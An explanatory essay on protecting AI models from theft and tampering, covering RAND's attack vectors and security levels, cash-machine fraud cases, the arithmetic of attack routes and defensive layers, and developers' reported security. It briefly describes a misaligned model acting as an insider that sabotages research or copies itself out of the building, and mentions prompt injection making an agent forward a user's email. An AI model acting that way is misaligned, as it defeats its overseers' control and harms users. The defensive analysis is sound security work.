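# Securing AI systems against determined attackers who go around the hardened parts

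## Why attackers go around the best-protected part

People who want to steal, tamper with or misuse an AI system seldom break through its strongest defence, because there is usually an easier way in. This is an old observation in computer security, the field from which AI security takes most of its methods. A company can encrypt its model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and run it in a sealed-off environment, and still have it stolen because a researcher left a spare copy on an unmonitored server.

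### The parts of an AI system and what attackers want from them

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are at the centre of an AI system. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. Software on specialised servers loads the weights and computes the answers. As safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds filters that check its inputs and outputs. Many developers also connect the model to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a program that executes code. A model that acts through tools is an agent. Engineers assemble each new version of the system through a build pipeline, which consists of outside code, data and automated steps. The system also includes the researchers, administrators, contractors and customers who hold passwords, approve changes and answer calls from people claiming to be from the help desk.

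Some attackers want to copy a model's weights so that they can use the model without paying to train it. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long overtaken both, but the incentive is the same. A thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

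Other attackers want to alter the model so that it misbehaves when they trigger it. This can also help with theft, because some developers use models to detect malicious network traffic, and corrupting such a model disables one of their defenses. Others only want to use the model without permission, either through a stolen account or by persuading it to answer requests it would normally refuse. With enough of its answers, they can train their own model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Some want to turn the model against its user, for instance by hiding text in a web page that makes an agent forward the user's email.

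The hardened core of a system is its most protected part, such as encrypted weights, a refusal-trained model or a sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep running code from affecting anything outside). A bypass is any way of reaching the attacker's goal without defeating that core, so what counts as a bypass depends on the goal. For example, encrypting the stored weights doesn't stop someone who wants an agent to forward the emails in a mailbox, and a model that refuses every harmful request doesn't protect against a thief who copies the weights and trains the refusals out.

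### Shamir's three laws

The best-known statement of the idea comes from cryptography. Adi Shamir, who invented RSA encryption with Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman and shared the 2002 Turing Award with them, presented three laws of security in his award lecture. The first, as quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004), is "Absolutely secure systems do not exist." *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports his examples of imperfect measures that are secure enough for what they protect. Postage stamps are a ridiculous security measure, he said, but they work for millions of people, and so do newspaper vending machines that trust each buyer to take only one copy.

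The second law is that "to halve your vulnerability, you have to double your expenditure." Read literally, this means that cutting vulnerability to a hundredth costs a hundred times as much. The law is a rule of thumb about diminishing returns rather than a measured relationship.

The third law, "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated," matters most here. In Kabay's account, Shamir said he knew of no major security failure in which the attackers had got in by heavy mathematical codebreaking. Another of his slides addressed his fellow researchers' belief that a provably secure system is secure, which he called "proven false by indirect attacks". A proof covers only the component and the assumptions that the mathematician wrote down, so an attacker can target a different component or violate the assumptions.

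Shamir repeated the laws at a later RSA Conference. Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* discusses them alongside the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA probably employs more cryptographers than anyone else, but it put its effort into weakening encryption standards and finding ways around web encryption.

The third law holds only "typically," though. In 2012, researchers discovered that a long-running operation had exploited a mathematical weakness in MD5, a function then used to authenticate software, to forge a certificate that appeared to carry Microsoft's signature. RAND lists this among several real attacks on cryptography, and expects that only a few capable states can break foundational encryption. The law is therefore a little less reliable for the strongest attackers than for ordinary ones.

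### What went wrong with cash machines

Ten years before the lecture in which Shamir offered his maxim, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had gathered cases in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993). He studied bank cash machines, which were the largest use of cryptography after government. He got access to the evidence as an expert for customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they denied making. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) put the dispute at 2,000 people, 13 banks and £2 million. He also interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

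The best-protected part of the cash machine system was the cryptography behind the PIN. The bank usually encrypted each customer's account number with a secret key and took four digits of the result as the PIN. The designers worried about codebreakers and wiretaps, but the thieves mostly used other methods. One bank clerk issued himself a second card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200, and the bank refused to believe the customer when she complained. Two men stood in queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up discarded receipts, on which the bank had printed the full account number. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes when anyone typed a fourteen-digit test code. A bank printed the code in its branch manual, and the losses began three years later. Theft from the post accounted for an estimated 30% of British payment card losses.

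A large British bank wrote the encrypted PIN onto the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Criminals took fifteen years to notice that a thief could change the account number on his own card to a victim's and type his own PIN. The PIN would match, so the machine would pay out from the victim's account without the thief having to break the cipher.

Managers also weakened security. At one bank, several departments together enforced dual control over unissued cards and PINs, so that no employee could handle them alone. Managers issued a circular abolishing the procedure to save money, and losses rose tenfold. According to Anderson, cash machine security was originally meant to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two members of staff conspired. Most banks seem to have missed this aim through implementation blunders, chaotic administration, or both.

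A later version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that only two of hundreds of documented failures of cash machine security involved technically skilled attacks. The three main causes of disputed withdrawals were program bugs, stolen post and theft by bank staff.

This count should be treated with caution because Anderson was working for the plaintiffs and could count only the failures that came to light. A thief who had obtained a bank's master key might have left no trace. The count also doesn't show that the banks wasted their money on encryption, since criminals may have turned to stealing mail because the encryption held. But the designers had a definite picture of who would attack and how, and it didn't match how the money was being stolen.

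### Nine categories of attack

The closest thing to a full list of ways into an AI system comes from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They included a technique if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The table lists the nine categories and the number of vectors in each.

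| Category | Vectors | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, among them zero-days (flaws that the maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed keys, widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Breaking or secretly weakening encryption and login systems, stealing master secrets |
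| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Wrong configuration, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Flaws or sabotage in machine-learning software, prompts that trigger code, copying a model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching disconnected networks, reading signals that hardware leaks, wiretaps |
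| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Planted devices, defeating door controls or secure hardware, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Suppliers' services and equipment, outside code, vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organisation |

Codebreaking appears in only one of the nine rows. The list covers only theft of weights, so it leaves out poisoned training data, as well as prompt injection (planted text that a model treats as instructions) except where the injection leads to code execution. An attacker who wants to turn an agent against its user has options beyond those listed.

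RAND concludes from the list that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. Each control stops only certain kinds of attack. Encryption protects a stored file, but not from a bribed employee who holds the key. Guards at a data centre stop intruders at the door but cannot stop a compromised software package that arrives over the network.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the nine categories used for weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and identifies 44 vectors. The researchers reason that no single measure can give complete protection because different vectors can each lead to a compromise on their own. Their experts also judged several vectors feasible for amateurs, the weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems,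 former employees, deception of staff, and compromised software packages like those that reached users of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. According to the paper, these attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures by the defender.

This closely matches what Anderson found in banks, although Anderson counted actual failures, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected ratings from about twenty experts. Know-how is also in conversations and people's heads, so one would expect human routes to matter more for it than for model weights.

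### Three ways past the main defences

RAND uses one of the nine categories, "Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether", only for paths to the data that avoid the security system because the security team was not thinking of them.

The simplest weakness is misconfiguration, where somebody sets a permission too broadly or the company writes a policy and never puts it into effect. In 2017 attackers held nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases to ransom after a common misconfiguration left them open without a password. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, through an access token that permitted more than its creator had intended. Of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, over 11% involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself.

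Copies of a model are harder to see. A team makes a backup, or a researcher takes a copy for a week's work and forgets it. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished weights, and the last of these may be nearly as good as the final model. Attackers who wanted Uber's user data found database backups in an environment that was less secure than the company's main one. Encrypting the main copy of a model does not protect a file that someone saved elsewhere before the encryption.

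The last form is the alternative way to log in. Most organisations have one for people who have forgotten a password, one for emergencies, and some old interface that nobody has switched off. Attackers got into Citrix, a software company, by trying common passwords through an old mail protocol, the sort of interface that can stay open after a firm has tightened its normal login. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles of their server clusters on the open internet without a password. RAND judges that finding such an entrance takes patient searching, but using it takes little skill.

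AI developers have created a newer way in of this kind by letting outside experts test models before release. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises work from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on how these evaluators get access. The researchers found that arrangements differ widely between companies and countries, with no common framework for granting or revoking access and no standard way to manage credentials. However well a developer secures its own staff logins, its security can still depend on how an evaluator in another country stores a key.

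### The arithmetic of routes

A vector is a single technique, and a real attack usually chains several. A route is one complete way for an attacker to reach the goal, whatever it passes through. An invented example shows why the number of routes matters. Suppose that a company's model can be stolen by five independent routes, with these chances of success in a given year: 10% through the hardened core, 20% through people, 15% through the build pipeline, 10% through the servers and 10% through a forgotten copy. The company stays safe only if all five fail. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.496, and the chance that at least one route succeeds is

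1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − 0.496 = 50.4%.

The company is slightly more likely than not to lose the model within the year, even though no single route looks alarming. The next table compares some improvements against an attacker who tries every route (middle column) and one who makes a single attempt by the most promising route (last column).

| Invented example | All five routes tried | Best single route |
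|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 50.4% | 20% |
| Core made 100 times harder (10% to 0.1%) | 45.0% | 20% |
| Core made perfect (10% to 0%) | 44.9% | 20% |
| People route halved (20% to 10%) | 44.2% | 15% |

Halving the risk from people reduces the total risk more than improving the core a hundredfold, or even making it perfect. In the formula, lowering one route's chance of success reduces the total by the size of that cut multiplied by the chance that all the other routes fail. The core starts at 10%, so improving it can remove at most ten percentage points, and nearly half of that reduction is lost here because some other route would have succeeded anyway. If Shamir's second law is applied to each route separately, which goes further than he did, the hundredfold improvement also costs a hundred times the core's present budget, while halving the people route costs twice the present budget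 for people.

If attackers in the example instead had a 60% chance of success through the core, the company should strengthen the core first. The argument is only against spending more on a part that is already the strongest.

Because attackers can choose their route, the defender's position is worse than averages suggest. Someone who picked one of the five routes at random would succeed 13% of the time. Someone who has studied the target picks the people route and succeeds 20% of the time, however much the company spends on the core. Once the company has halved the people route's success rate, the attacker moves to the build pipeline, at 15%. A determined adversary, who has chosen this target and changes method after each failure, gets closer to the first column of figures than to the second. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that against a persistent attacker "the attack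 surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is all the points at which someone could try to get in. On this view, deleting the forgotten copy is better than guarding it. In the example, deleting it lowers the total chance of a successful attack from 50.4% to 44.9%, as much as a perfect core would.

This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but real routes share causes. A good monitoring team lowers the chances of success on all of them at once, and a careless company is careless in many places. If successes tend to occur together, the total chance falls, at the extreme to the 20% of the likeliest route. If they never coincide, it rises to the plain sum of 65%. Halving the chance of success on the people route remains the better choice at both extremes, though in the second case by only a tenth of a percentage point. Uncertainty about the inputs is a more serious problem.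 The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on how feasible the familiar digital attacks are, but disagreed widely on supply chains, physical access and human intelligence. A company will therefore know the least about several of the routes around its core.

### The arithmetic of layers

An attacker needs only one route, but must get past every layer of defence on it. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth. If two layers each miss one attack in ten (again, an invented figure) and fail independently, an attack has a 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, chance of getting through both. Nearly every security standard recommends layering because it can combine mediocre defences into a good one.

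Now suppose that both layers accept the same administrator's password, and that in 5% of attacks the attacker has stolen it. Neither layer stops those attacks. The layers work as before in the other 95%, so the attacker's total chance of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, about six times the 1% calculated without the shared password. Adding a third layer that accepts the same password lowers the total only to 5.1%, and no number of further such layers can bring it below 5%. Reducing the chance of a stolen password from 5% to 1% lowers it to 2% with the original two layers. Shared causes therefore raise the attacker's overall chance when they affect layers, although they lower it when they affect routes.

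A single password that opens every layer of security is a realistic worry. Experts told RAND that even in organisations with several layers of access control and encryption, certain people hold "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance, and this can include all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal departments and have little technical training. An attacker who deceived one of them could get through every layer.

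Aircraft designers use different kinds of backup to guard against a single cause of failure disabling them all. In a later version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson describes the instruments that show an airliner's pilots which way is up. Two are electrically powered, and behind them are an older one driven by air pressure and a 1920s design that runs on a battery, so a power failure cannot stop all four. He nonetheless thought redundancy inadequate for computer security, because running several weak ciphers in succession need not produce a strong one, and a backup that takes over unnoticed can hide a fault that engineers would otherwise have found and fixed. He wanted designers to write down every assumption on which security depends, because many of the subtler mistakes occur where one component relies on a property that the next was never built to guarantee, as happened with the encrypted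 PIN on the magnetic strip.

Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for a single fault that would disable every layer of defence at once. His chance of finding one depends on his resources. In RAND's assessment, software-based monitoring and a modest number of layers can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty may have one for each layer and another for the monitoring. Two layers that are almost independent against a criminal gang can therefore give little more protection than one against a leading state.

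## Choosing which attackers to withstand

How much protection an AI system needs depends on who wants to break into it. Defences that stop criminal gangs may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, while a small firm whose model interests only hobbyists would waste money on defences built against spies. Before buying anything, whoever secures a system therefore has to decide what to protect, from whom, what would count as withstanding an attack, and for how long the system must do so, and then set the level of protection accordingly.

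### What to protect

Not every developer needs to guard its model weights, even though they are the obvious asset. RAND notes that once a company has published a model's weights, it gains nothing by securing its own copies. The company may still have unpublished research to protect, or customers who would suffer if someone tampered with the next version.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of what to protect. It is a first draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government and data centre companies. The list includes the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them (which an attacker could poison) and their outputs (which a rival could use to distil a copy). The standard aims to keep all of these secret, unaltered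 and available. RAND's scale for weights covers only theft, so a company that mainly fears sabotage cannot rely on that scale alone to decide which attackers to withstand.

Different assets also suit different thieves. Anyone who can pay for the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. The method can then improve every later model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every model they trained afterwards more usable. A company may reasonably protect its weights against a state and its research only against opportunists, or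 the other way round.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each class has a security level (SL) of the same number, which describes the protection meant to withstand attackers in that class.

| Class and level | One operation is roughly comparable to | Who runs such operations | What the security level promises | Independent layers |
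|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | "Can likely thwart" these attempts | None specified |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, with their own attack infrastructure | Professional hackers, and strong groups on low-priority targets | Can likely thwart most of them | None specified |
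| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Can likely thwart them | Two |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Can likely thwart most of their standard operations | Four |
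| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their few top priorities | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them | Eight |

For levels up to SL4, RAND expects a system to "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states may have large numbers of zero-days. Eight layers protect a system much better than two only if no shared weakness, such as one administrator's password, lets an attacker through all of them.

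The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service can attack one company at OC4 and another at OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations, which is less than the upper budget for one OC5 operation, although a state would spend that OC5 budget over several years. A company therefore needs to judge whether its model would be among the few things that a leading state wants most, because asking only whether China could steal it is too vague for planning.

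Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's OC5 attacker unchanged, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. Their main example of an AI company that might face such an operation is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models do most of the work of building better ones. States would then have strong reasons to obtain the models or to stop a rival from having them. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building, though their first draft has no measures specific to such a model.

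RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because it thinks robust defence against either takes a similar investment, not because they attack in similar ways. An SL3 system therefore needs two partly different sets of measures. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that has nothing to fear from organised crime but employs people who could copy its model should look at what each level covers rather than rely on the labels.

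Security teams often rate a system by the price of breaking it, for example by saying that a flaw in a popular browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. This works poorly against states, because a state that already has the flaw can reuse it for little money. The relevant figure is the cost of one more operation. RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and acts in secret. A company whose own government might seize its computers or pressure its staff would be much harder to protect than the table suggests.

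### How RAND drew up the scale

The scale is based on expert opinion. RAND conducted 32 interviews, according to its methodology chapter (31 according to its conclusion): six with national security officials, six with security industry experts, fourteen with staff of leading AI companies, four with independent AI experts and two with specialists in insider threats. The researchers asked how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each of the 38 attack vectors against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They recorded the answers as scores from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high).

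In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) uses one attack vector to show how widely attackers' abilities differ. An amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. Exploiting the flaw would bring the attacker closer to the model's weights but would not by itself amount to stealing them.

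RAND then used the scores to place many of the defences, putting each in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it defends against. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders need not defend against those eight. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts to account for how defences work together.

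RAND based the scores on the centre of expert opinion, setting aside claims that documented attacks contradicted. The scores are not true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of vectors and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought wrong. Experts disagreed most about access to zero-days at scale and about side channels, which reveal secrets through what hardware gives off, such as radio emissions. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

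Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but their disagreement carried over to the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. A company that fears a leading state is therefore relying on the part of the scale that experts trust least. RAND suspects its scores are too low for such attackers, because officials said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

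### What counts as holding out, and for how long

RAND's definitions put no percentage on "likely", and the feasibility scores each concern a single operation. An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose that a company has a 95% chance of stopping any one operation by a state agency, that five operations come each year, and that each succeeds or fails independently (all three are invented figures). The chance of stopping all of them is

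0.95⁵ = 77% over one year, and 0.95¹⁵ = 46% over three years.

To have a 90% chance of getting through the three years, the company would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each operation, which means letting through only about one in 140 rather than one in 20. Even this assumes that the operations are independent, which is optimistic because a determined adversary learns from each failure.

The company has to decide how long the asset must stay safe. For a research secret, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask how long the technique will stay useful and how soon somebody else will discover it. Some secrets give an advantage for weeks and others for years. The commercial value of weights also declines. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continues, a rival can train an equal model after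 two years with about an eighth of the computing power, and has less reason to steal the old one. But a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models have appeared, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

The company must also define what counts as failure. A large model's weights take time to steal because the files are so big, and a security team that notices the theft and cuts the connection partway has still protected the model. But a thief may finish copying a secret that fits into a few lines of code before anyone could react.

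### Why research secrets are harder to protect than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a second scale for research secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker, and each level adds to the matching level for weights. They drew on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Six of their 44 attack vectors are specific to secrets: former employees, coaxing people into talking, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows.

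A company can't confine a research technique to a few servers as it can with model weights, which RAND's SL2 already bans from laptops. The technique is in code, design documents, slides and chat messages, and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. Many engineers need to know it to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from a model's behaviour. Participants in the workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

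The main defence is therefore to split up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with access lists, ISL4 separates them by encryption, and ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The higher levels also affect employees' personal lives. At ISL4, employees report personal relationships and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague might notice something odd. ISL5 adds on-site living quarters and limits on travel.

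OpenAI has used a light version of this. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, describes an "information tenting" policy that greatly reduced the number of staff who could see new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, employees on the project had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Researchers understandably resent such rules, since one project often needs an idea from another.

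### Picking a level

RAND's scale connects security measures to the attackers they can withstand, but it doesn't tell a company which level to choose. That depends on how much the company and the public would lose if an attack succeeded. If a firm's model will be worth stealing for two years and its realistic attackers are extortion gangs and an employee about to join a competitor, the firm needs SL3, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. A developer whose model can automate AI research may need SL5.

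RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and has everyone else work with them through software that makes copying difficult. From SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and enforces the important limits in special-purpose hardware, which may require changing its data centres.

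Some of this work takes years, so a company that waits until the strongest attackers appear will be too late. RAND therefore makes an exception for measures with long lead times, which a company in a hurry should start before it finishes the lower levels. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to such measures, including buildings and hardware. They want developers to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of the decision. This is a sensible compromise for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5, though it still pays for preparations it may never use.

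### Where the developers stand

There is little public evidence of which security levels AI developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no developer had published its level.

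The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately replied to it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and, as Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out, does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

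The report suggests slow progress when compared with Thiergart's guess of May 2025. But both are informal judgements, and they may not measure the same thing. "At SL3" can mean that a company has put RAND's list of SL3 measures in place, or that it would withstand an OC3 attack. RAND offers its lists as rough benchmarks, not as a pass-or-fail test.

A company that has fully reached SL3 can stop criminals but not states, which is how press accounts interpreted the companies' rating. A company just below SL3 may also be unable to stop some OC3 attackers, including insiders.

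According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required. Its protections therefore cover only part of RAND's OC3 category, apparently including criminal groups but not the most capable insiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest risk report also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. If a model can act as an insider, the insider threat is growing.

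Both companies replied to the Financial Times. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it used several layers of defence, some of them AI-assisted. Neither company disputes the rating in these accounts.

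Anthropic's admission is more useful to an outsider than OpenAI's answer because Anthropic names the attackers it does not expect to stop, while OpenAI has described its security measures. Babel lists fingerprint checks at the door, isolated computers for much of its technology, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Some of these resemble what RAND asks for at its higher security levels. But a list of strong measures doesn't show which class of attacker a company could withstand, because a weaker attacker may still get in through a gap elsewhere. RAND argued in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies, which often define their levels by the attackers to be kept out, lacked concrete plans for the security measures.

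### Who should pay for more protection

Few people in this debate dispute that stronger security would be expensive. Rosen, now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the Financial Times that withstanding China would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. She also said these changes would slow the work and carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, goes further, saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

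Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found much the same among their experts. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its cost disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it for a given company, but neither group generally denied the need or the cost. Views also differed by professional background. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio leaks, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

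A company that decides alone will probably choose too little security. Security slows the company's own research, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on other people. The company also falls behind any competitor that accepts weaker security. A legal requirement would address both problems for the companies it covered, which is a good argument for Neuberger's position. But it would not bind foreign competitors, and a badly written one could make companies focus on formal compliance instead of closing their actual security gaps.

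Government security methods may also not transfer well to AI companies. Thiergart supports SL5, but argues that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Many technical staff are not American citizens, and the best engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She would rather reward companies that reach a security level, for example with cheaper electricity. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help.

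How much a developer must give up for security can also change. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this neither necessary nor feasible. RAND responds that researchers can use a model through a restricted interface without being able to copy it, which removes much of the conflict. The business case for keeping models online may change as well. RAND assumed in 2024 that companies must do so to serve customers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving the public. If they are right, a developer would lose fewer sales by taking such a model offline, although its researchers would still work more slowly.

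### When attackers have AI to help them

The OC classes describe human effort, and AI lets attackers do more with the same effort. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) examines cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and measures how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. Anthropic considers the risk more pronounced across the whole course of an attack, where attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, than in finding software flaws in bulk, which many commentators worry about most. Anthropic can study misuse of its own models far more easily than misuse of other companies' models, so the cases may not be typical.

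AI also finds flaws. Thiergart mentioned in May 2025 that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to discover a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. She said people had considered this a relatively high bar for a model.

As a rough calculation, if "several weeks" means one month, "several months" means four months and "years" means three years, then an OC2 operation takes 1 person-month of work, OC3 takes 40, OC4 takes 1,200 and OC5 takes 36,000. Each class therefore takes 30 to 40 times as much labour as the one below. An attacker whose AI tools multiplied their output by that factor would move up about one class in terms of labour. RAND's definitions allow for this, because an operation only has to be "comparable to" one with a given number of people and need not employ that many.

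AI can supply labour, but it doesn't give a criminal gang legal cover, a wiretap on a national telephone network or a spy already on the company's staff. It will probably narrow the gap between gangs and states most for purely digital attacks and least for attacks that depend on state power or physical access. Leading states can use AI too, and RAND has no class above OC5 for operations that AI makes more capable. As OpenAI's reply suggests, defenders also benefit from AI, but not necessarily as much as attackers.

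The scores behind the security levels estimate what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. Under RAND's rule, a defence moves to the list for a lower level once weaker attackers have a realistic chance of succeeding with the attack it stops. A company that completed the 2024 list for SL3 may therefore no longer be safe from OC3 attackers. It needs to redo the scoring whenever AI tools improve noticeably, and to leave a margin if the asset must stay safe for years.

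Codebreaking may be the next ability to spread. In the week of the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other American officials said that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. According to Gupta, the NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Attackers who obtain an encrypted copy of a model's weights today may therefore be able to decrypt it while the model is still valuable. The discoveries are also research secrets, and if the reported ratings are right, the companies holding them cannot yet keep out a leading state.

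## Attacks through users, staff and their accounts

An attacker who logs in as an authorized user doesn't have to break any encryption, because the system decrypts the data for him. The login may belong to a customer, an employee or a contractor, or to the attacker himself if he opens an account under a false name to copy the model. The hardened core works as designed in all of these cases, so defenders have to limit what any one login can do and notice misuse.

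### Stolen accounts and AI keys

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Software that calls an AI model over the internet usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Because programs need these keys while they run, companies often keep them on public-facing web servers, along with the passwords for their databases and cloud services.

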